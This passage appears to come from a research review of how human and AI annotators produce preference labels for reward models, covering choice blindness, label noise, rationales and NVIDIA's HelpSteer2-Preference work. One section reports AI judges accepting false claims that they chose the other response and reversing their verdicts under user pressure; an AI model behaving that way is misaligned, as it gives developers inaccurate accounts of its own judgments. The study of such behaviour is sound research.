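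The second result is more convincing because it has a known right answer. In the MT-Bench test, Tripathi and colleagues measured changes from the judge's original preference, not accuracy, so a flip is not always a mistake. A coarse scale also makes flips rarer. A judge that gave every response a 6 would never flip, but its scores would be useless. The four judges are also old now, and current models may be less affected by these rewrites.

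### Why seeing both responses matters

Switching from ratings to choices usually changes two things at once. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the evaluation mode, which is whether people see the options together or separately, from the evaluation scale, which is the kind of answer they give.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) varied only whether people saw both options or just one. He asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer who had to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, and those who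 saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade average was but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Seeing both candidates made the difference in experience meaningful.

An experiment with CD players supports this. One player held 20 discs, and the other held five but had less sound distortion. People who saw only one player offered $256 for the larger one and $212 for the better-sounding one. When the researchers told people the usual range of distortion figures, the offers changed to $177 and $222. People who saw both players preferred the better-sounding one with or without that information.

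For model responses, this predicts that comparison gives more weight to qualities such as completeness. A rater may not realise that a response lacks an important step until another response includes it, whereas a spelling mistake is obvious without a comparison. Length may gain weight too, because few people know how long a good answer should be. Bansal and colleagues' side-by-side ratings are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would be to show raters examples of very good and very bad answers first, then check whether their ratings of single responses moved closer to their choices between pairs.

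#### The most important attribute

The kind of answer people are asked to give also affects their judgment. In a 1988 study by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, which Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who had to choose picked the one with better technical skills. Others saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers typically implied a preference for the one with better human relations.

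Tversky and colleagues proposed that the most important attribute, which they called "prominent", gets more weight when people choose than when they match values. Both tasks show the two candidates together, so this effect doesn't depend on seeing them side by side. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) found that people give the prominent attribute less weight when using rating scales than when choosing, but more than when matching.

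If annotators see correctness as the most important quality, they should therefore give it more weight when choosing between two responses than when rating each one. That would favour using choices, at least for factual questions. The claim in Bansal and colleagues' abstract would fit this prediction, but their examples are too few and too mixed to confirm it. HelpSteer2 has both attribute ratings and a choice for each pair, so researchers could use it to see which attributes predict choices better than they predict overall ratings.

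#### Shared features

The previous section argued that a contrastive reason leaves out whatever two responses share. The choice itself may also neglect these shared features. *Cancellation and Focus* (Houston and Sherman, 1995) proposes a model in which people cancel the features that two options have in common, then give extra weight to the unique features of the option they start the comparison from.

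The evidence for full cancellation is mixed. *Subjective Importance of a Common Feature Decides Its Consideration in Multi-attribute Decision-making* (Wang and He, 2021) describes an experiment with two apartments that had the same good features but different bad ones. People rated both apartments lower when they saw them together, as we would expect if the shared good features cancelled out.

Wang and He's results suggest that people discount shared features rather than ignore them. The data came from 67 students who compared pairs of environmental projects on money cost, time cost and success rate. The students had to hover over a box to see each value, and one attribute was always the same for both projects. If they had looked at all three attributes equally, the shared one would have received a third of the looks. It received 22% when it was time cost, which people considered the least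 important, and 31% when it was success rate, the most important.

They also changed the shared value from poor to good. This moved preferences by an average of 1.03 points on a nine-point scale for time cost and 1.76 for success rate. The averages ignore the direction of each change, so part of each figure is random variation, but the gap between them still suggests that shared features have more influence when they are important.

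For model responses, this predicts that annotators will mostly overlook small shared faults, such as a clumsy introduction, but will give some weight to serious ones, such as dangerous advice. The Age of Empires example is consistent with the first part of this prediction. Testing it properly would require adding the same fault to both responses in many pairs, varying its severity, and counting how often annotators mention it in each format.

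In *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, Dhar and Sherman (1996) found that people were more willing to choose when the options' unique features were good than when they were bad. Annotators may therefore call more ties when two responses differ mainly in their faults.

The other concerns order. Hodges reports in *Reasons for the Referent* that the unique features of the second option tend to influence preferences too much. In two studies, asking people to list reasons before they rated the options reduced this effect. If that carries over to annotation, asking annotators for a reason before they choose could make their labels less sensitive to order. GPT-3.5's frequent reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data show that AI annotators can have order effects too, though not necessarily from the same cause.

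#### Choosing and rejecting

The wording of the question may also matter. The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that asking people which option to reject does not always give the opposite result from asking which to choose. Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results, so it is a weaker basis for predictions than the work on joint and separate evaluation.

Consumer researchers Laran and Wilcox found that people think less about the option they would normally prefer when rejecting one of two options than when choosing one. Improving the other option also affects their decision more when they are rejecting.

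By analogy, asking annotators which response is worse might produce different winners from asking which is better, especially when the response an annotator would normally dislike has an unusual strength. Bansal and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues asked only for the better response, so their results can't show whether this happens. A simple test would be to give half the annotators each wording on the same pairs.

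### Is comparison still the better format?

There are good arguments for comparison despite these effects. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes it as simpler than absolute scoring and says that annotators agree more when they use it. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that AI judges' comparisons correlate better with human preferences than their separate scores do.

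Comparison can also correct plain mistakes. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set judged it more favourably than people who saw only the larger set judged theirs, but people who saw both preferred the larger set.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. If every annotator prefers the more confident response, they will agree perfectly while rewarding a shortcut feature. If the human preferences used as a benchmark also came from comparisons, a better correlation with them may partly reflect the shared format.

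The claim that comparison reveals small differences has better support. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison nearly always gave a winner and picked up differences that the scores had missed. This helps with best-of-N selection, because a tie forces the developer to pick at random.

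Finer scores might provide some of the same benefit, though. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared the two formats for judging academic papers. The advantage of comparison disappeared when the researchers evaluated each method at its own base rate. They concluded that the two methods ordered the papers about equally well, and that the apparent advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale. People's ratings can also separate responses that look equal side by side. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, the ratings differed in 57% of the pairs that people judged equal when comparing them directly, although noise probably accounts for some of those differences.

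The right format also depends on how people will use the responses. Hsee and colleagues give the example of someone who compares loudspeakers in a shop and buys an ugly pair because it sounds slightly better. At home, without the other pair, the buyer can't hear the difference but sees the ugly speakers every day. Most chatbot users likewise read one response at a time, so comparison may exaggerate differences in style that they would never notice. Factual errors are a reason to use comparison, because they can do harm even if the user doesn't notice them. An annotator is more likely to catch a wrong date if the other response gives a different one.

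Comparing two responses makes both useful and irrelevant differences between them more visible. A contrastive reason could help a developer tell these apart. For example, the developer could discard a label if the reason was "A sounds more confident". But a judge swayed by an assertive tone might cite accuracy as the reason.

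## What happens when annotators are asked to justify a choice

Researchers have tested whether annotators misreport what drove a choice and whether asking for a reason changes the choice.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. As The Scholarly Kitchen's *Experimental Sleight of Hand and Choice Blindness* (2021) describes, they then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

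Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on annotation. Fifty online workers each saw 20 pairs of AI responses side by side and picked the better response in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations with human preference labels. After ten of these choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, the response was the one the participant had just rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

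Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, which is close to the 13% that Wu gives for the original photographs. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected.

One participant compared two responses to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and picked the one that explained the link through the planet Venus. The justification page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second response for "specific and accurate information" and cited its line about the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, which the chosen response did not contain.

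That example comes from the smallest group of undetected swaps. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to sort all 200 justifications by which response they described.

| Kind of justification | What it contained | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 (9%) |
| Recall | Details from the response the participant had picked | 69 (34.5%) |
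| Accepted | Details from the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Generic | Praise that could fit either response | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 "accepted" justifications clearly defend a response the participant had not chosen. The 69 in the "recall" group describe the response the participant did choose, so they may be sound reasons for that choice. Excluding objections and generic praise, 62% of the justifications match the original choice. People invented reasons much less often than the 91% non-detection rate suggests.

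Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said in the justification that the response was the wrong one. Nine people never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Still, 42 clear inventions in 200 is a lot, and they would be hard to filter out because the undetected justifications were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Generic justifications such as "Good response. I like it" may be sincere, but they add nothing to the label.

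### The label comes before the reason

In an ordinary pipeline, the platform stores the label when the annotator clicks, and the annotator writes the reason afterwards, if at all. Wu's swaps also came after the click, so they could not have changed the participant's choice. Wu describes undetected swaps as producing a "corrupted training signal". That would be true if a platform displayed the wrong response and then let the annotator's confirmation overwrite the label, but a normal platform has no reason to swap responses.

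Wu has a better argument that later labels could suffer. In earlier studies, people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice carried that false preference into later choices, and people shifted their voting intentions after researchers secretly reversed their political answers. But these effects also began with researchers swapping an answer. The experiment is good evidence that people can invent reasons for a choice between two AI responses, but it is only weak evidence that their choices were wrong.

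A more worrying result for labels is that the same participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Wu gives 63% as the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Many of the participants' pairs must have been close calls, and someone with hardly any preference has little to remember when the wrong response appears a moment later. Choice blindness might therefore be rarer on pairs with a clear winner. In one study of moral opinions, which people presumably care about more, participants noticed a third to a half of the swaps.

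The experiment also did not ask for a contrastive reason. Participants had to explain why one response was good without seeing the other. If they had seen both and been asked a question such as "Why is this one better than that one?", they would probably have caught more swaps, because they could have recognised the response they picked. Some might still have defended the wrong one. A researcher could test this by keeping both responses in view, marking the rejected one as chosen, and asking why it is better than the other.

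Annotators seem to pay more attention to the response they choose than to the one they reject. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. Annotators reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. When they reread anything, they usually finished on the chosen response, which de Langis and colleagues suggest was a final check before submitting. A question that also asks what the rejected response lacks might send annotators back to it. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, though this doesn't show that making people reread would improve their labels.

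### AI judges told they chose the other response

AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs each. After a judge chose a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

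The judge could catch a false attribution by rereading its first answer, which was still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first answer that gave the choice without any reasoning. Four judges accepted the false choice significantly more often in this version, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One judge accepted it less often, and six caught nearly every false attribution in both versions. The abstract's claim that acceptance surged "from near-zero to over 50%" describes the most extreme case.

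Pressure had a much larger effect than a false attribution. When the user correctly stated the judge's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 judges because a coding error mixed the two conditions for the others.

Wu also concludes that judges accepted false attributions more often when their first preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as "weak" whenever the judge had picked the response that the human annotator rejected. A judge can disagree with the annotator and still be confident, so the finding links accepting false attributions to disagreement rather than to low confidence.

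Developers normally get a judge's critique and verdict in one pass, with nobody contradicting it, so these results don't imply that its verdicts are unreliable. The results matter more for a developer who stores only the verdicts and asks for the reasons later. If a data error reversed some of those verdicts, several of these judges would often justify the wrong ones. The judges are also fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

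### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu tested how much harm wrong labels do, whatever their cause. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) on them as scalar reward models. Wu measured accuracy on unaltered test pairs and the reward margin, which is the average score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

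DeBERTa's margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's did when about 33% were. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Wu argues that developers who watch only accuracy would miss the damage.

A smaller margin is not always damage, though. Suppose a reward model correctly gives one response a probability of 0.88 of winning, which is a score difference of 2. If 16% of labels are then reversed at random, that response wins a share of

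0.88 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.16 ≈ 0.76

of the comparisons, and the score difference that fits best is about 1.1. The margin has dropped by more than 40%, but the same response is still ahead. The model has simply learned that the labels are less certain. Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, so shrinking every difference in proportion would not change its picks. In reinforcement learning, smaller rewards count for less against the penalty for drifting, but the developer can adjust the penalty.

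On 11% of test pairs, DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels flipped ordered the scores differently from the version trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, it did so on 20% of pairs. This disagreement is better evidence of harm than the margin is, though two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starts would probably also disagree on some pairs.

Wu also ran best-of-N selection with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and judged the selected responses with the clean reward model. Selection helped less as more labels were flipped, and it stopped helping at 50%. This was inevitable, because flipping a random half of the labels removes all the information in them. Wu stresses that the corrupted models' own scores kept rising with N, but random scores would rise too, since the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 32.

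#### Close pairs

The effect of wrong labels depended on which ones were wrong as well as how many. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, in one case on the pairs with the largest margins and in the other on those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact in both models, while flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's rankings differed from the clean version's on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

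If wrong labels on close pairs do more harm than wrong labels on clear pairs, that is a problem for annotation, because people are least reliable on close pairs. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss partly supports this, since a correctly labelled pair pushes on the scores with a strength of 0.50 when the score difference is 0, but only 0.12 when it is 2. When the label is wrong, however, the clear pair pushes harder, at 0.88 against 0.50, so by the same reasoning flipping clear pairs should do more harm. Until someone explains the result, it is a reason to check close pairs carefully, but not yet a general rule about reward models.

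#### Length

Wu also reports that reward models relied more on length as labels got worse. In the main text, the correlation between length and reward grows from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. But the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order.

The appendix gives Pearson correlations for every level, and they show a smaller increase. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped and to 0.29 with 30%, then fell to 0.15 with 50%. Wu attributes the fall to scores shrinking toward zero, but shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave a Pearson correlation unchanged. The safest reading is that moderate label noise made this shortcut somewhat stronger. The jump from 0.16 to 0.39 should not be quoted as a measured increase.

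### Can asking for reasons make choices worse?

The work described so far concerns reasons people give after choosing, but thinking about reasons beforehand can change what they choose. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students evaluate brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well.

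JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* summarises the likely explanation that introspection drew people's attention to noticeable features that had little to do with quality. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, but a reason that happens to come to mind can lead them away from these.

Having to defend a choice to someone else can also strengthen a bias. The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson reported in 1989 that it strengthened the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular once people see a clearly inferior version of it. The effect needs at least three options, so it applies more to annotators who rank several responses than to those who compare two. More generally, annotators may pick whichever response is easiest to defend, such as one that lists steps over one with a well-judged tone, because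 the steps are easier to point to.

Tasting jam is a poor model for judging factual answers, however, because a taster can't look anything up the way an annotator can check a date. The jam results are more relevant to style, humour and emotional support, where a good judgment may be hard to put into words.

The effect of asking for a reason also depends on when annotators write it. A reason written after the label is final can't change that label, although writing it might change how they judge the next pair. If they write the reason first, they may abandon a good first impression, but the order of the responses may also influence them less, as in Hodges's studies.

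### Can asking for reasons make labels better?

The best evidence of a benefit comes from web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search query. In one version of the task, workers gave only a judgment, while in the other they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five people judged each of 700 pages in each version, for the same pay. The researchers compared the judgments with existing expert ones and ignored the copied text.

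| | Judgment only | Judgment with copied text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

These figures treat each page as either relevant or not. The extra requirement added little time once workers were used to it. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds when they had to copy text and 27 when they didn't.

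Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, think requiring a rationale makes people reflect more and discourages random clicking. Finding a plausible passage to support a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly, and a worker who makes one up is more likely to get caught. The experiment did not separate these effects. Crowdworkers can also choose their tasks, so careless ones may have avoided the version that required a rationale. Under any of these explanations, the gain should be smaller among trained annotators who already read carefully.

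When McDonnell and colleagues kept only the judgments whose copied excerpts overlapped with another worker's, the accuracy of the combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%. They also had a second person review the first worker's judgment and excerpt. The first worker was wrong on 22% of pages, and the reviewer corrected about four-fifths of those errors without introducing new ones.

None of this work involved a choice between two texts, and copying a passage is different from writing a reason. Kutlu and colleagues prefer excerpts because a program can check whether the quoted words are on the page, which it could not have done for the free-text reasons in Wu's study.

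Developers could apply the same idea to pairs of responses by asking annotators to quote the passage in each that decided the choice. In the treaty example from the first section, the annotator would copy both dates. A second person could then check the choice by reading two short quotations. The method is less suited to omissions, such as a missing warning, because there is nothing to quote. McDonnell and colleagues had a similar problem with pages made up mostly of images, so they let workers type a fixed phrase instead, and workers did so about 10% of the time.

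None of the reward model studies covered so far ran a comparable experiment. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to justify every choice, so its data can't show whether their labels would have been worse if they hadn't had to. A developer could test this cheaply by giving the same pairs to two groups of annotators, asking only one group for reasons, and scoring both groups on pairs with a known right answer.

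### Preferences that form during the task

An annotator's reason for a choice can only be accurate if there was a preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't reflect one. They draw on research on surveys and decisions, which describes non-attitudes, where people answer despite having no opinion, and constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out.

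Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated model responses on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, because the neutral answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the person had in mind.

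They sorted 44 such cases and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. They had chosen only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the percentages describe unstable ratings, not ratings in general. PRISM participants also rated each opening response alongside up to three others. A greeting may have looked good next to one set of replies and poor next to another, in which case the scores would differ because of the comparison and not because the participant lacked an opinion.

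In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. More consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so inconsistency may not average out as random noise would. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

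#### How often people repeat their choices

Repeated choices test the consistency of pairwise labels more directly than repeated ratings do, because ratings can drift without the preference changing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, but with so few repeats, this gap could be due to chance. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some people may have changed from a slight preference to a tie.

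A much larger study found more stability on a different kind of question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs came up twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when each patient was better on several features, and less often when nearly everything favoured one patient. Keswani and colleagues point out that some changes may be legitimate, such as when someone adopts a better view after reflection. Asking people to write a short reason each time could help distinguish these changes from lapses of attention, if the reasons are accurate.

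People can be very consistent with their own earlier judgments when the question is descriptive. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators still disagreed a good deal about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.373). Judging similarity differs from judging quality, but the result suggests that people's judgments of model responses need not be unstable. It also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that judges agree more about attributes than about winners.

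When an annotator explains why they chose A rather than B, the observation that A gives a date and B does not may be more stable than the judgment that the date matters most.

### Do stated reasons match what people reward?

An annotator could give a sincere and stable reason for a choice without identifying what drove it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. According to Wu, the rightmost pair was almost four times as popular as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. People cited differences in quality that did not exist.

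Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for a similar gap in PRISM. The 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. They then rated 29,347 responses to their own prompts. After each conversation, they rated how well their top response did on each quality and how much that quality influenced their choice.

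Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among responses to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100, after controlling for which model wrote the response and other measured features. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, and refusals with lower ones. Longer responses may have contained more of what people wanted, so these results don't prove that people rewarded length itself.

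Participants who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. But when the researchers first tried simple text measures, such as counting numbers and names to estimate how informative a response was, these participants did not reliably give more weight to the matching measure. Most of the text measures were also poor guides to what people perceived, so this mismatch may reflect poor measurement more than a lack of self-knowledge.

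The reasons participants gave for individual choices followed a similar pattern. They were closely related to how well participants thought the response did on the same quality (standardised association 0.55), but only weakly to the difference in length (0.045) and the matching text measure (0.031). Chen and colleagues note that participants gave their reasons and perceptions on the same form after the conversation, which probably made the two look more closely related.

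An annotator who writes "A is more informative" may therefore be honestly reporting an impression that length helped create. In the same data, people perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. A developer who searched the reasons for the word "long" would miss this effect. The previous section suggested removing labels with bad reasons, such as "A sounds more confident", but this would catch only the shortcut features that annotators are aware of and willing to name.

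When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves, the reasons people gave in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.55 to 0.76. This consistency doesn't show that the reasons were accurate, because someone with a fixed but mistaken theory of their own taste would be equally consistent. The weights that people's ratings implied for features such as length barely correlated between halves, at 0.02 on average. But a typical participant had only six conversations, so simulations gave similarly low correlations even when people's weights were stable.

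More concrete comments predicted choices better. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. The program that searched the comments missed most indirect requests, so the result covers only people who were fairly explicit. Even so, using these comments improved predictions of which response a person would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better general model with no personal information.

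This favours asking annotators about features that anyone can check. An annotator who says response A is more helpful could also say whether its extra length made it better or worse. Developers would still need to measure length directly, because the answer records only what the annotator believes about its influence.

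## Training a reward model to write human reasons

The most direct way to use annotators' reasons is to train a model to write them. Researchers at NVIDIA tried this in October 2024 with HelpSteer2-Preference. They describe it as the first open preference dataset to cover general requests and include human-written reasons.

### How NVIDIA collected the reasons

The data company Scale AI gave each task to three to five annotators. After rating both responses, each annotator chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked the pair as too bad to be worth comparing. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look closely at small differences. They told annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to search the internet when unsure of a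 fact.

Annotators got much less guidance on the reason itself. They wrote it in a free-text box, and one of the few rules was to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". The reasons averaged four sentences, or about 100 words, and 98% mentioned both responses, so nearly all were contrastive at least in form.

The reasons probably varied in quality, since even the sample reasons in the guidelines did. In one sample, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case item markers, and the reason given against Response 2 is that it starts with a capital "D" and gets its facts about respiration wrong. In another, the reason is only that both responses take slightly different angles and that "one could consider" the first better for its additional information.

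A language model sorted the reasons by topic. About 78% discussed helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% clarity and 24% length, while only 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take the low figure for style as a sign that annotators focused on substance. The figure could also mean that style influenced annotators without their noticing, as length may have done in the PRISM data.

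### Filtering the choices

For each task, the team averaged the three judgments closest to one another. They discarded the 10% of tasks where those three spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the task would be discarded. The team also dropped the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

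Most of the rise in agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 came from the first two filtering steps, which brought it to 0.843. The higher figures measure agreement among the judgments that were kept, not among annotators in general. Keeping the closest three of five judgments would raise agreement even if people answered at random. Still, the filtering seemed to make the data more useful. When the team put the high-disagreement tasks back, their reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

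Annotators' choices also seem to have contained information that their ratings lacked. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated equally, but the extra information doesn't seem to have been limited to those pairs. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. Further training on the annotators' choices raised its score to 93.7, while further training on choices the team inferred from the ratings brought it to 92.9.

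### The Pairwise Justifier

Wang and colleagues built the Pairwise Justifier, which imitates annotators' reasons, to test whether those reasons added anything to the choices. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. Before training it, they moved the sentence naming the better response to the end of each reason and dropped the 7.6% of reasons that had no such sentence. Given a new pair of responses, the model writes its own explanation, and a program reads the winner from the final sentence.

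The training loss is the usual one for imitating text:

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | prompt, both responses, w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) in the annotator's text. The loss is low when the model gives each of the annotator's tokens a high probability.

This loss shows one way imitation could go wrong. A 100-word reason has more than 100 tokens, but the verdict depends on only one, the "1" or "2" after "@Response" in the final sentence. Nearly all the rest of the loss concerns the annotator's wording. Two annotators could make the same point in different words, and the model would incur a loss for failing to predict each one's wording.

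The team also trained versions that wrote less. The table compares their RewardBench scores with those of two scalar reward models.

| Training target | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then winning sentence | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Winning sentence only | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Label only ("1" or "2") | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
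| Scalar: best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scalar: helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The version trained on bare labels was the only one with no human reasons, and it beat the version trained on full reasons by 1.9 points. The second row still includes some reasons, since about 47% of the winning sentences contain the word "because".

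Wang and colleagues suggest that a model given only the label can infer why one response is better, and that this works better than relying on human explanations. They add that their data covered only about 6,600 general tasks with free-form reasons, and that a different domain, a larger dataset or more structured guidance could change the result.

#### Where the reasons hurt

The overall scores don't show how much the effect varied by category. Training on full reasons lowered the score by 6.0 points in Reasoning, which covers maths and code, and by about 2 points each in Chat and Safety, but raised it by 2.2 points in Chat-Hard.

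Chat-Hard is also the category that Wang and colleagues consider closest to their training data, since both involve telling a great general response from a good one. They suspect that this kind of reasoning carries over poorly to safety, maths and code. If so, the reasons may have helped where they were relevant and hurt elsewhere. This explanation is tentative because the gain is small and the team did not report repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. For each setup, they tried several learning rates and checkpoints and reported the result with the best RewardBench score.

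The number of reasons mattered more. Training with one reason per task instead of up to three lowered the Chat-Hard score from 82.2 to 71.7, close to the 70.2 that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gets without this training. Wang and colleagues think several reasons show the model more than one way to reach the same choice. Having several reasons may also make it harder for the model to fit one annotator's phrasing. The 6,600 tasks may have been too few for a fair test of imitation.

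### Reasons and format are separate questions

The Pairwise Justifier and the Bradley-Terry model differ in more than their use of human reasons, so the gap between 88.1 and 92.7 doesn't show that reasons lowered performance by 4.6 points. The Pairwise Justifier takes both responses as input and generates text, while the Bradley-Terry model takes one response at a time and outputs a number.

The best Bradley-Terry model also used the strength of each preference. Its loss is

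loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a clear winner therefore counts three times as much as a close one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which learned only from which response won, scored 91.5.

The gap of 4.6 points can then be split into three steps.

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the written reasons | 88.1 → 90.0 | +1.9 |
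| Replace the written verdict with a scalar score | 90.0 → 91.5 | +1.5 |
| Weight pairs by preference strength | 91.5 → 92.7 | +1.2 |

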